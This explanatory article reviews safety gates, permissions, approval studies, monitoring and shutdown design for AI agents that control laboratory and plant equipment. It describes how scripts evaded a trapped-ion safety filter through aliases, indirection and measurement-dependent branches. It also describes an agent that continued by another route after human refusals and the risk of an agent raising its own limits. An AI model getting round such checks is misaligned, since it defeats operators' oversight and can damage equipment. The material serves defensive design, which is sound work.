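*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, combines barrier functions with a procedure for checking each command. When the agent submits a request, the software reserves the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the change, including the path between the start and the end, and tests the result against the limits. The instruments act only if the simulation passes. The software stops them if the measurements differ too much from the prediction, and at the end it confirms that they reached the intended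 state.

In the paper's main example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling could handle, and the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. Both plans would have passed a limit on the total amount of catalyst, since they differ only in the rate of addition.

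The procedure is modeled on database transactions, which leave the data unchanged if they fail. But some chemical steps can't be undone. If the software stops after adding half the catalyst, for example, it can't take the catalyst out again. For irreversible steps, nearly all of the protection comes from the simulation, which must be accurate for the particular reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends quick, simple models for familiar operations and detailed ones for dangerous operations. For new reactions, it suggests conservative assumptions until experiments show how much heat the reactions release.

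There is little evidence yet on how well the full framework performs. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention, but it reports no controlled comparison of laboratories with and without the framework and leaves deployment results to a later version. It proposes useful measures for such a study, including how often the software refuses safe operations and how quickly it responds to a hazard.

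### A tested gate for trapped-ion experiments

Researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland have tested a similar gate much more extensively. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own programs for ion-trap experiments, which hold charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and control them with lasers. The agent can write any code, but it can't run the code unless a separate program, the safety filter, approves it.

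The filter issues single-use tokens, each authorising one call with exactly specified contents. Before issuing a token automatically, it scans the agent's code for forbidden constructs, such as attempts to start other programs. It then runs the code in a simulation, which lists every operation the real hardware would perform. An ordinary program compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits for the device involved. No AI model takes part in the decision. Sensitive actions, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, need a token from a person.

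The agent could still do useful work within the gate's limits. At Duke, it wrote a five-stage calibration, from cooling the ions to measuring how long they kept their quantum state. The operator advised it on one stage, mainly about data quality and the length of the procedure.

The team then tried to defeat the filter on the Maryland system, using the real control hardware but no signal from trapped ions. They ran 1,932 scripts through it, including a control set of 631 realistic calibration scripts, and about 250 further tests of the token system and other internal parts. The filter stopped every attempt to exceed a configured limit through the normal commands, including attempts that hid the value in machine units or built it up in a loop. The team could not reuse a token or transfer it to another call.

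All 631 calibration scripts passed the filter. If they are representative of normal work, the true rate of false refusals is probably below 0.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the filter's fixed rules, but a fixed rule can refuse a sound program as consistently as a dangerous one. The filter is designed to reject one class of program that may be legitimate.

Some programs choose their hardware operations based on a measurement made during the run. The simulator follows only one path through such a program, because its simulated light detector always reports zero. A program that applies a safe voltage after a reading of zero and a dangerous one after any other reading would therefore look safe. Simulating every path soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no measurements already produce more than a million paths. The filter therefore tries to recognise and reject such programs,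 but it can miss those that are worded indirectly.

QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, says that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That is true only if the scripts that got through are not counted. Some exploited weaknesses that the team intends to fix, and others involved what the team considers the operator's responsibility, such as a missing limit. The distinction would probably not matter to the owner of a damaged laser.

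Every script that evaded the filter used some form of indirection, such as calling a device through an alias, while none of the 631 ordinary scripts did. Wang and colleagues therefore propose replacing the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. This would probably stop many of the evasions, but it would also block legitimate code that used a construct missing from the list.

The team blocked the agent from using two pieces of equipment. The filter's settings mark the valve that releases oxygen into the vacuum chamber as forbidden, so any script that tries to operate it fails. The oven that supplies atoms has its own power supply, which the agent is not connected to. The oven is better protected, because a mistake in the filter's settings could give the agent access to the valve but not to the oven.

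### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

In the Carnegie Mellon pilot of MHS, the system blocked six faults that tested whether it would start a run when something was wrong. According to noze, the faults were a missing plate, a plate turned the wrong way, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop.

The system blocked these faults before any device moved, which matters because a robotic arm may already be holding something over an open instrument if a missing plate is detected only halfway through a transfer. The faults also include errors that simple range limits can miss. Every coordinate sent to the arm could be within its limits while the plate at its destination was facing the wrong way.

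noze rightly calls this a small sample. Even if the six faults had been chosen at random from all those the laboratory might face, a system that blocked only 61% of faults would pass such a test about once in 20 attempts. They also all concerned whether the equipment was ready. None was an excessive value, a dangerous combination of permitted settings, or a deliberate attempt to get around the driver. Digital Trends also reports the six blocked faults, but neither account says how often the system refused to start when nothing was wrong.

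### Letting the agent write a fixed program

An owner can also use the agent to develop a program and then run the program without the agent. Anthropic describes Claude repeatedly adjusting a laser and watching the beam through a camera until it understood the effect of each change. Claude then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, without further reasoning by the model.

People can inspect a fixed program. It can't follow an instruction hidden in a later maintenance ticket unless someone has written it to read tickets and act on them. The reactor's owner could review a heating program, record its hash and have the gateway run only that version.

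QuEra's laser recovery program is the best-measured example. The company's earlier script repeated the steps a person would take. According to noze, it succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. Four instances of Claude then worked in a cycle overnight. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran it on the laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change.

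The result was a decision tree that reads the instruments before choosing what to adjust. If the laser's frequency has barely moved, the program changes only one or two controls. By morning it succeeded in 96% of development runs and took about six seconds.

The final test ran 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance, and the laser recovered in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). QuEra traced the five failures to a single condition in the test rig. The program did not report success in any of them, and the laser was back on target before the next trial each time. During the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times without any deliberate disturbance, and QuEra says automatic recovery worked every time.

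The improvement over the earlier script is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the published accounts don't give the number of trials behind the 58% figure or show whether the disturbances were the same. Accounts of how long the earlier script took to write also differ. QuEra's press release (2026) says four specialists spent two to three weeks on it, while noze says several months and Digital Trends says months. The difference affects estimates of how much labour the agent saved, but not the 695 recoveries.

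A fixed program can still contain mistakes that reviewers miss, and it is hardly safer if nobody understands it. QuEra says that its engineers reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof of success. Because its program depends on measurements, a simulator that followed only one path, like the one in the trapped-ion gate, could not have checked it fully. Hundreds of trials on the real laser provided better evidence, and QuEra could run them because a failed recovery does little damage. Nobody could test a program for preventing explosions this way.

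The approach suits tasks that recur in much the same form. Tuning the laser meant searching through combinations of 12 settings, so QuEra kept the agent in the loop and relied on limits enforced outside the model. The system detected every setting that made the laser lose its frequency and reversed the change. On the reactor, the same method could correct a slightly high set point, but it could not remove a reagent already in the vessel.

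### Where limits fail

A limit can be enforced correctly and still fail to protect the equipment. The operator supplies every limit in the trapped-ion gate, so if a voltage maximum is set ten times too high, the gate will allow voltages up to ten times the correct maximum. Some limits also apply to several devices together. If three channels feed one laser beam, their combined power can damage a component even when each channel is within its own maximum. The gate prevents this only if the operator has set a limit for the total.

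Correct values can also go out of date. The filter stores approved scripts so that it doesn't have to simulate identical ones again. If the operator lowers a limit from 80 °C to 75 °C, an old script that heats to 78 °C stays approved until someone cancels the approval. Wang and colleagues leave this to the operator because repeating every simulation after each change would take too many resources. Attaching the version number of the limits to each approval, and rejecting approvals that don't match the current version, would take fewer.

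Other failures occur because the checker's model of the equipment is incomplete. The trapped-ion filter checks only the operations in the current script, so it does not recheck values left over from earlier runs. Its simulator also lacks some features of the device drivers. The paper is inconsistent about undeclared devices. According to its description of the design, the filter blocks them and refers the call to a person, but its table of test findings lists them as passing. An owner using the software should test how the filter handles an undeclared but harmless device.

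Adding sensors helps only if they can distinguish the states that matter. *Safe-SDL* recounts a case from earlier work in which an automated synthesis produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The laboratory added nuclear magnetic resonance, which is sensitive to a molecule's structure. Without that second measurement, the system could not reliably enforce a rule such as "continue only if the product is present".

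A gateway that automatically approves every "read" command leaves another gap. An instrument that measures the reactor's composition might open a sampling valve and draw off some of the contents, so an agent could drain the vessel one sample at a time. The trapped-ion system had a similar problem in software, where a tool that scans a folder for experiments could run an agent-written file before the filter had reviewed it. The team has left this path open for now because closing it would slow the agent down. Owners should therefore classify a command by what it does to the equipment and the computer, whatever its name.

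The agent must also be unable to change the rules. If it can edit the file that contains the 80 °C limit, it can raise the limit to 95 °C, perhaps because it concluded that the old value was a mistake. It must also be unable to change the program that reads the file or use any switch that turns checking off. In the trapped-ion system, the filter runs under its own restricted account, and the agent's connection lets it submit requests but not open a command line on the filter's computer.

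This separation is harder to keep when an agent helps to write the driver, as MHS allows. A person can review the finished limits and then store them where the agent has no write permission. *Safe-SDL* anticipates laboratories that widen their own limits as they gain experience, which would speed up research into new conditions. But if the software can raise a limit based on the agent's own results, a misread thermometer could eventually cause it to raise the temperature limit as well as the temperature. The mechanical cut-out's setting should change only when a person adjusts it by hand.

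## Permissions and human approval

A command can stay within every safety limit and still be one that nobody wanted the agent to send. A set point of 70 °C may be harmless to the reactor but ruin the experiment inside it. The owner must therefore decide which choices the agent may make, which need human approval, and who is responsible for the result.

### Giving the agent its own account

An agent that works through an engineer's login has all of the engineer's access, though its task may need only a small part of it. Manufacturing Business Technology warns that such an agent can spread a well-meant change across connected systems in seconds. The owner also can't suspend the agent without locking out the engineer, perhaps just when the engineer needs the controls.

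If the agent has its own account, the owner can give it fewer rights, suspend it separately and find its commands in the logs. Two agents that use the same reactor need separate accounts. If they share a tool server, the server has to record which agent sent each command. Each account also needs a named person responsible for it.

A draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlines a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. In a later post based on public comments, NIST says many of the weak practices around agents are decades-old problems in identity systems. Plants may therefore be able to use much of what they already know about managing accounts.

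Some agents start helper agents, which makes it harder to decide who has access. In the trapped-ion experiments at Duke, the main agent used short-lived helpers to write code and read logs, but Wang and colleagues connected only the main agent to the safety filter. A helper could write faulty code but could not send it to the equipment.

Credentials should expire soon after the work ends. If a reactor run lasts six hours, a credential valid for seven hours allows for some delay. The equipment must be able to handle a credential expiring during a run, and the agent should still be able to request a stop after its other permissions have ended.

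A person may also want to authorise a repeated action without approving it each time. In the trapped-ion system, a person can issue an authorisation for a set number of uses. It remains valid across sessions, and the operator can revoke it at any time. Someone could forget to revoke it, so adding an expiry date would be useful.

### Separate grants

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. For the reactor, the owner could divide that access into four grants:

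| Grant | What the agent could do | A suitable restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | See the temperature, stirrer speed and past runs | Exclude measurements that use up or damage the sample |
| Changing settings | Move the set point | A fixed range, for the reserved run only |
| Using up materials | Add reagent, draw samples, discard the contents | A total for the whole run, with irreplaceable samples excluded |
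| Changing control programs | Replace the PLC's logic or alarm limits | Withhold from the agent |

Permission to use materials is easy to overlook, because a command to add reagent looks much like a command to change a temperature. A limit of 5 millilitres per addition would still allow an agent to put 200 millilitres in the vessel through 40 additions. Preventing this requires a limit on the total volume added.

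An agent without permission to load control programs can still help write them. It can save a draft in a folder for a control engineer to review and load from their own account. This takes longer than letting the agent load the program, but someone who tricks the agent can't use it to remove a reactor's interlock.

### Stopping a reaction in Washington, repeating one at Carnegie Mellon

Two laboratories that used the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) delegated very different decisions to their agents. At the University of Washington, doctoral student Zihao Song had an agent supervise quantitative PCR, which copies a piece of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. The instrument plots an amplification curve, which shows how the amount of DNA grows with each cycle.

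According to elmerdata.ai, the agent watches the curve and, when it reaches a particular pattern, asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, the agent halts the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C. Anthropic's shorter summary includes the halt but leaves out the question, so a reader could easily think the agent decides on its own.

The researcher decides whether to stop the reaction, but only when the agent chooses to ask. If the agent fails to recognise the pattern, it does not ask, and the reaction continues. A laboratory that copies this arrangement should therefore set a maximum number of cycles and decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

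The Carnegie Mellon agent repeated its dose-response experiment without asking anyone. It rejected the first curve because the fit was poor, with an R² below 0.9. (R² measures how closely a curve matches the data, and a perfect match scores 1.) elmerdata.ai separates three powers here: judging the measurement, using a fresh plate and changing the experiment. Discarding the old plate and accepting the new result were further decisions:

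| Decision | What the agent did | How a laboratory could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data good enough? | Rejected the first curve | Fix the required R² before the run |
| What happens to the old plate? | Discarded it | Store rejected plates until a person has seen the data |
| May the run use more material? | Took a fresh plate | Allow two plates per night |
| What should the next run test? | Lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre | List the concentrations it may choose |
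| Is the work finished? | Accepted the second curve | Require a person to compare both curves |

Permission to repeat an experiment until the data look good can produce misleading results, even if an expert might well have made the same choices. Suppose a faulty test gives an acceptable curve by luck one time in five. An agent allowed five attempts would get at least one acceptable curve 67% of the time. Fixing the number of attempts and keeping the rejected results would let a reader see how the agent reached the final curve.

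elmerdata.ai notes that the published account does not explain who set the boundaries of the agent's authority or how. It suggests naming the responsible people before a run, including those who approve the procedure, issue and revoke access, review departures from the plan, interrupt the run and investigate a disputed result. In a small laboratory, one person might do several of these jobs. Anyone who approves a range in advance should also answer for what the agent does within it, because nobody will review those commands individually.

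### What the person needs in order to decide

A person who approves a request needs relevant evidence, enough time, an understanding of the alternatives and the power to refuse. The evidence may come from several steps before the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

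Similarly, a request to heat the reactor's contents to 70 °C can look ordinary to an approver who doesn't know that the agent added a volatile solvent two hours earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers should see. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
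|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information helped considerably, although they took longer and refused slightly more safe requests. The benefit of reorganising the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The linked version also gave no advantage when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. The requests concerned email, documents and purchasing, so the exact rates may not apply to laboratories.

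The software that writes a summary can also miss violations. The team's monitoring program detected 89.2% of them in a separate test, so it would have left about one in nine out of the reviewer's summary. When the program lacks evidence, it reports the gap instead of treating the action as safe. An approval screen for the reactor should likewise report when the thermometer has stopped responding, because the last reading may still look reassuring long after it has become inaccurate.

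People who approve an agent's actions need understanding as well as information. Manufacturing Business Technology describes a hypothetical technician who loses her remote connection after a software update. An agent advises her to remove the update, and doing so restores the connection. She has the authority to refuse, but neither she nor the agent considers that the update fixed a serious security weakness.

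A refusal also has to restrict what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If someone refuses to let a reactor exceed 70 °C, the refusal should cover every command that could heat it past that temperature, including one that starts a stored heating program. The study also suggests that approval requests should include whether an action can be undone, which would help a reviewer distinguish a reversible action, such as changing a set point, from an irreversible one, such as adding a catalyst.

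### When nobody is there to answer

According to noze, while working on QuEra's laser, Claude often stopped for confirmation before an action it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra preferred too much caution to too little.

Pausing for human approval is reasonable when an agent controls a laser on a test bench, where a pause mainly wastes time. In a chemical reactor, the reaction may continue during the pause. If the agent stops halfway through adding a reagent, the contents may keep heating themselves, so the equipment should enter a safe state before the agent waits for an answer.

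Claude also chose when to ask for approval, and a newer model might ask less often. A fixed rule outside the model should therefore specify which actions need approval, though the agent can still ask about anything else it judges risky.

The laboratory could reduce the pauses by deciding before the evening which actions need no confirmation and by having someone available to answer the remaining questions. Having a person approve every experiment would be impractical. In one stretch of QuEra's work, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, or about one every two minutes and 40 seconds.

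### Approval by reflex

People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them. The largest measurement comes from software development, where Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

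The testers knew they were in a study and not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than an engineer running a real reactor would. Anthropic also published the figures to support a feature that replaces most approvals with an automatic check. Still, the decline from 17% to 5% is large enough to take seriously. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

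*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

Explanations don't necessarily solve this. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on automated advice unless the explanations made the advice easier to check. In another study they cite, an interface helped people find errors in agents' logs faster but made them falsely confident.

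Owners should be careful about treating past approvals as evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A laboratory that lets its agent heat the reactor further because staff approved the last 200 requests may be relying on approvals that staff gave without reading the requests.

People seem more willing to question a whole plan than a single action. Users of Anthropic's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections probably concern taste or efficiency rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. In the trapped-ion experiments, the operators' most useful advice was also about the overall approach. For example, they told the agent that it had exhausted one way of reducing magnetic noise, advice that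 reviewing individual voltages would not have prompted.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two alternatives to approving every step. A person can approve a plan once, or the software can interrupt that person only when an action crosses a set boundary. A laboratory can combine them by approving a plan for the evening and reviewing any departures from it.

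### Reviewing 400 commands or eight

Suppose an agent sends a reactor 400 commands each night and a person takes 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 200 minutes. The laboratory could instead approve a range of commands in advance, including set points from 20 °C to 70 °C and additions of up to 5 millilitres, so that the person reviews only commands outside that range. If 2% of the commands, or eight a night, fall outside it, reviewing them takes four minutes.

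Those four minutes may be scattered through the night, so someone still has to be on call. If no one is, the agent may wait until morning, as at QuEra.

The larger drawback is that nobody sees the other 392 commands before they take effect. The agent could ruin the batch with a command that is within the range, such as heating the contents to 65 °C instead of 60 °C, or repeating a 5-millilitre dose because it never received confirmation of the first. The range would also allow the agent to send a correct temperature setting to the wrong sample.

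Reviewing every command could in principle catch these mistakes, but it is much less effective when approval becomes reflexive. Suppose five of the 400 commands each night are harmful, and one of them is outside the range. If a tired reviewer of all 400 refuses 5% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the reviewer stops one harmful command every four nights on average. A reviewer who sees only eight requests, with good evidence, might refuse 76% of the harmful ones, the best rate in Hossain and colleagues' study. That reviewer would stop the harmful out-of-range command on about three nights in four, but would never see the four harmful commands inside the range. The rates come from different tasks, so the comparison is only illustrative, but either way more than four of the five harmful commands get through on average.

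The laboratory can narrow this gap without reviewing everything. It can limit the total reagent for the night and compare each command with the approved plan. It can also respond to measurements. *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) recommends a compulsory human checkpoint whenever measurements leave their expected range. This could catch a permitted set point that made the contents heat unusually fast.

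A person could also review a random sample of 20 of the 392 commands the next morning, which would take ten minutes. The sample would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular command, but if the agent had made the same mistake in 50 commands, it would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The review would be too late to protect that night's batch, but it could keep the mistake from being repeated in the next one.

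Some actions should never reach a reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of supervising a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group reviewed each action individually, another set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and a third relied on automatic review.

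Setting rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but it blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than individual approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and tended to approve what the agent asked for. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

The owner could let the agent choose reactor set points up to 70 °C automatically, require a person's approval between 70 °C and 75 °C, and block anything higher, so that a tired reviewer can't approve 90 °C. The range that needs approval should be narrow, and requests should be rare enough for someone to read them.

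### Records of permission and of events

After a ruined batch, an investigator needs to know what people authorised, what the agent requested and what the equipment did. Helleckes and colleagues recommend logs that cover what the system measured, proposed and executed. For the reactor, the record of one request outside the approved range might contain:

| Time | Source of the entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
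| 02:14:05 | Command gateway | Agent R2 requests 72 °C, and the approved maximum is 70 °C |
| 02:14:06 | Approval system | Sends the request to the duty chemist, with the last hour's readings |
| 02:16:40 | Approval system | Duty chemist approves 72 °C for one use before 02:30 |
| 02:16:41 | PLC | Set point changes from 68 °C to 72 °C |
| 02:19:10 | Independent thermometer | Contents at 72 °C |

The approval record should preserve what the chemist saw, because the chemist may have relied on an old temperature still showing on the screen. It should also identify the plan and the version of the limits in force. The clocks on the approval system and the PLC need to agree. If the PLC's clock were three minutes slow, the set point could appear to have changed before the chemist gave permission.

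elmerdata.ai would also keep the sample identities, calibration, software and driver versions, failures and any changes to the analysis. These details matter when a result is disputed. An investigator who knows only that the reactor reached 72 °C can't tell whether it contained the right sample or whether the thermometer was correctly calibrated.

The agent's transcript can't replace this record. It contains the model's messages and the results its tools returned, so a faulty driver could put a false temperature in it. If the agent starts a program that continues after the conversation ends, the transcript may omit most of what the equipment did. It may also omit work by people, such as the Tetsuwan employee who carried a plate to the centrifuge. The transcript is still worth keeping because it may help explain why the agent made a request.

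Software outside the agent should write the main record of its actions. Hossain and colleagues' recorder captures the calls an agent makes and their observed effects, not the agent's description of them. The trapped-ion system writes every authorisation decision and execution call to a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. When Wang and colleagues tested the log, they could neither forge nor erase entries.

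Such a log covers only the commands that pass through the gateway. During its initial deployment, the trapped-ion system kept a separate route that bypassed the filter, and a laboratory with a similar route would need to record its use elsewhere. Readings taken directly from the equipment can also show activity missing from the log. If the heater's power meter shows a rise at 03:00 and the gateway's log has no matching command, the investigator knows to look for another route, a fault or a person at the controls.

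## Detecting trouble, stopping an agent and recovering

To save a batch, someone or something has to notice the trouble during the run, although a log can be used afterwards to explain what went wrong. With the heater at full power, the hypothetical reactor goes from 60 °C to 80 °C in ten minutes, while detection at industrial plants tends to take hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey of 696 practitioners, whose organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025.

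### Four things to watch

| What the owner watches | Trouble it can reveal | Trouble it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | An unfamiliar computer contacting the PLC, or a burst of writes | One wrong value in an ordinary message from the agent |
| The PLC's program and alarm limits, compared with a trusted copy | Replaced logic or a missing interlock | A bad set point, which leaves the program unchanged |
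| The agent's commands, recorded at the gateway | A repeated dose, or a temperature outside the approved plan | Commands sent by another route, or altered later by a faulty driver |
| The physical process, through sensors the agent can't alter | Overheating, a jammed stirrer or a false reading | Harm that no sensor measures, such as the wrong sample in the vessel |

Suppose the agent believes the false maintenance note about the thermometer and raises the set point from 60 °C to 75 °C. The usual tool server sends a well-formed message to the usual PLC, and the PLC's program still matches the trusted copy. Intrusion-detection software finds nothing, because no intruder has touched the control network. The gateway's log and a separate thermometer both provide evidence of the error, but monitoring software can detect the error only if it has the planned set point for this run, 60 °C, for comparison.

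Comparing two records can also show where a fault lies. If a compromised driver receives a request for 60 °C but sends 90 °C to the PLC, the gateway's log will contain 60 and a recording of the network traffic will contain 90, a mismatch that points to the driver.

Many plants have too little data for such comparisons. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, Dragos found that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring. In 2025, 30% of its incident response cases began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most of them nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the SANS survey also suggests that coverage is poor. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that only 13% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack across their office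 and industrial systems. In SANS's separate survey on AI threats, also covered by Help Net Security, 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

### Measuring the process separately

Conventional monitoring tracks what the control system ordered, which may differ from what happened. In an opinion piece for Cybersecurity Magazine, Hagai Galili gives the example of a motor that confirms a command to stop while a sensor downstream still measures flow. He recommends reading the raw electrical signals from sensors and actuators over separate wiring, so that an attacker who controls the PLC and the HMI can't falsify the readings.

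The reactor's owner could compare the temperature with the heater's reported power. Full power adds 2 °C per minute, so 25% power should add about 2 °C in four minutes. If a separate thermometer shows a rise of 8 °C in that time, the heater is probably at full power, whatever the HMI displays. A reaction that gives off heat could also explain the rise, but the operator would need to know about that just as urgently.

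Galili is an executive at SIGA, which sells this kind of monitoring, and he reports no measurements of how well it works. Xia's simulated grid gives better evidence for the idea, because readings from independent meters stopped most unsafe requests. Galili goes too far in suggesting that an AI agent cannot manipulate this evidence. As he acknowledges, an attacker can cause gradual harm while every value stays within its normal range. 75 °C may be normal for one recipe but ruin another, so a laboratory that changes recipes daily has to take its expected values from the plan for each run.

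### Stopping the agent and stopping the heater

Ending an agent's session prevents new requests, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent chose only the set point, the PLC keeps holding that temperature, which is fine at 60 °C but dangerous at 90 °C. If the agent started a script that controls the heater directly, the script may keep running, or crash and leave the heater on. Helper agents and jobs waiting in a scheduler can also send commands after the session ends.

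A watchdog timer deals with silence. It counts down, and every message from the program controlling the heater restarts the count. If the count reaches zero, the timer switches the heater off. Suppose the script crashes at 60 °C with the heater at full power, and the watchdog allows 30 seconds of silence. The heater adds 1 °C in that time, and the heat stored in the metal around the vessel can add another 6 °C, so the contents peak at 67 °C. More generally:

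peak temperature = T + 2t + 6

where T is the temperature in °C at the last message and t is the timeout in minutes.

| Temperature at the last message | Peak with a 30-second timeout | Peak with a five-minute timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 67 °C | 76 °C |
| 70 °C | 77 °C | 86 °C |
| 74 °C | 81 °C | 90 °C |

Even 30 seconds is too long at 74 °C, so the owner would also have to prevent the heater from running at full power above 73 °C.

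A watchdog that trips after 30 seconds without a message would interrupt many healthy runs if the messages came from the AI model, which can take minutes to decide. They should therefore come from the small program that runs the heater. The model can have its own, longer timer, which returns the heater's set point to a safe value when it expires.

A watchdog checks only that messages keep arriving. An agent that requests 90 °C every ten seconds keeps restarting the count, and so does a script stuck in a loop that never reads the thermometer. Requiring a fresh temperature reading in each message would catch the stuck script, but only a temperature limit would stop the agent. Once the watchdog has shut off the heater, the heater should stay off until a person has checked the reactor. Otherwise an unreliable connection could turn the heater on and off all night.

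*Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a system that combines OpenShell, the software Tecan uses, with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on a separate processor. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine a misbehaving agent within milliseconds, but the article mentions no independent test. Even if the claim is true, a heater that the agent has turned on will stay on unless something else turns it off.

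### Equipment that has to keep running

Cutting the power to everything can be worse than leaving it on. Suppose the reaction gives off enough heat to warm the contents by 1 °C per minute at 75 °C. If an emergency stop turns off the cooling water along with the heater, the contents will reach 80 °C in five minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, as many do. Stopping the stirrer can let hot liquid or unreacted chemicals collect in one part of the vessel.

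A shutdown plan for this reactor would turn off the heater and reagent pump, keep the stirrer and cooling water running, and set the vent according to the reactor's contents. Elsewhere in the laboratory, freezers and incubators need to stay on to preserve samples, and an ion trap loses its ions if its field goes off. Other systems can also depend on building equipment. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) gives the example of a chiller whose failure takes down the servers it cools.

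The PLC should hold this shutdown plan so that one signal can start it even when the agent and the network have failed. Staff can then block the agent's new commands at the gateway, start the plan, cancel any scripts and queued jobs, and finally revoke the agent's credentials. Revoking the credentials first might stop a script from turning the heater off. To rehearse, staff can fill the vessel with water, disconnect the agent at full heat and record the peak temperature, which would also test the 6 °C estimate for stored heat.

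### A defence agent that reboots live processes

Letting software respond to attacks is appealing when they can succeed within minutes, but it risks disrupting the process. Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide for manufacturers, that an intrusion prevention system could even stop safety functions by accident.

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defence agent to decide when a reboot is worth the disruption. The agent is a small program that learned by trial and error, not a language model. Their test network was a software imitation of a plant, with two HMIs, an engineering workstation and two PLCs that each controlled a water tank. The attacker started in the office network and tried to break into one of the supervisory computers, learn how it controlled the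 tanks, and tamper with them.

The defence agent couldn't see any of this directly. Every 30 seconds it received six packet counts, one for all traffic between network segments, one for each supervisory computer and one for each PLC. It could then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset rebooted the target and changed its network address and credentials, which removed the attacker's access to it.

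To learn what attacks look like in the traffic, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of these periods, or about 14 days. They used the recordings to build a faster simulation. Each training run covered 50,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps each. Training took about an hour on a laptop processor.

The best agent kept 500 guesses about the state of the network and updated them after each set of counts. If the attacker was tampering with a tank in 150 of the guesses, the agent put the probability of tampering at 30%. The team then tested the trained agents on the imitation plant, running each agent 20 times against each of three types of attacker. One type went for the tanks as fast as possible, another explored first, and the third avoided recently reset machines.

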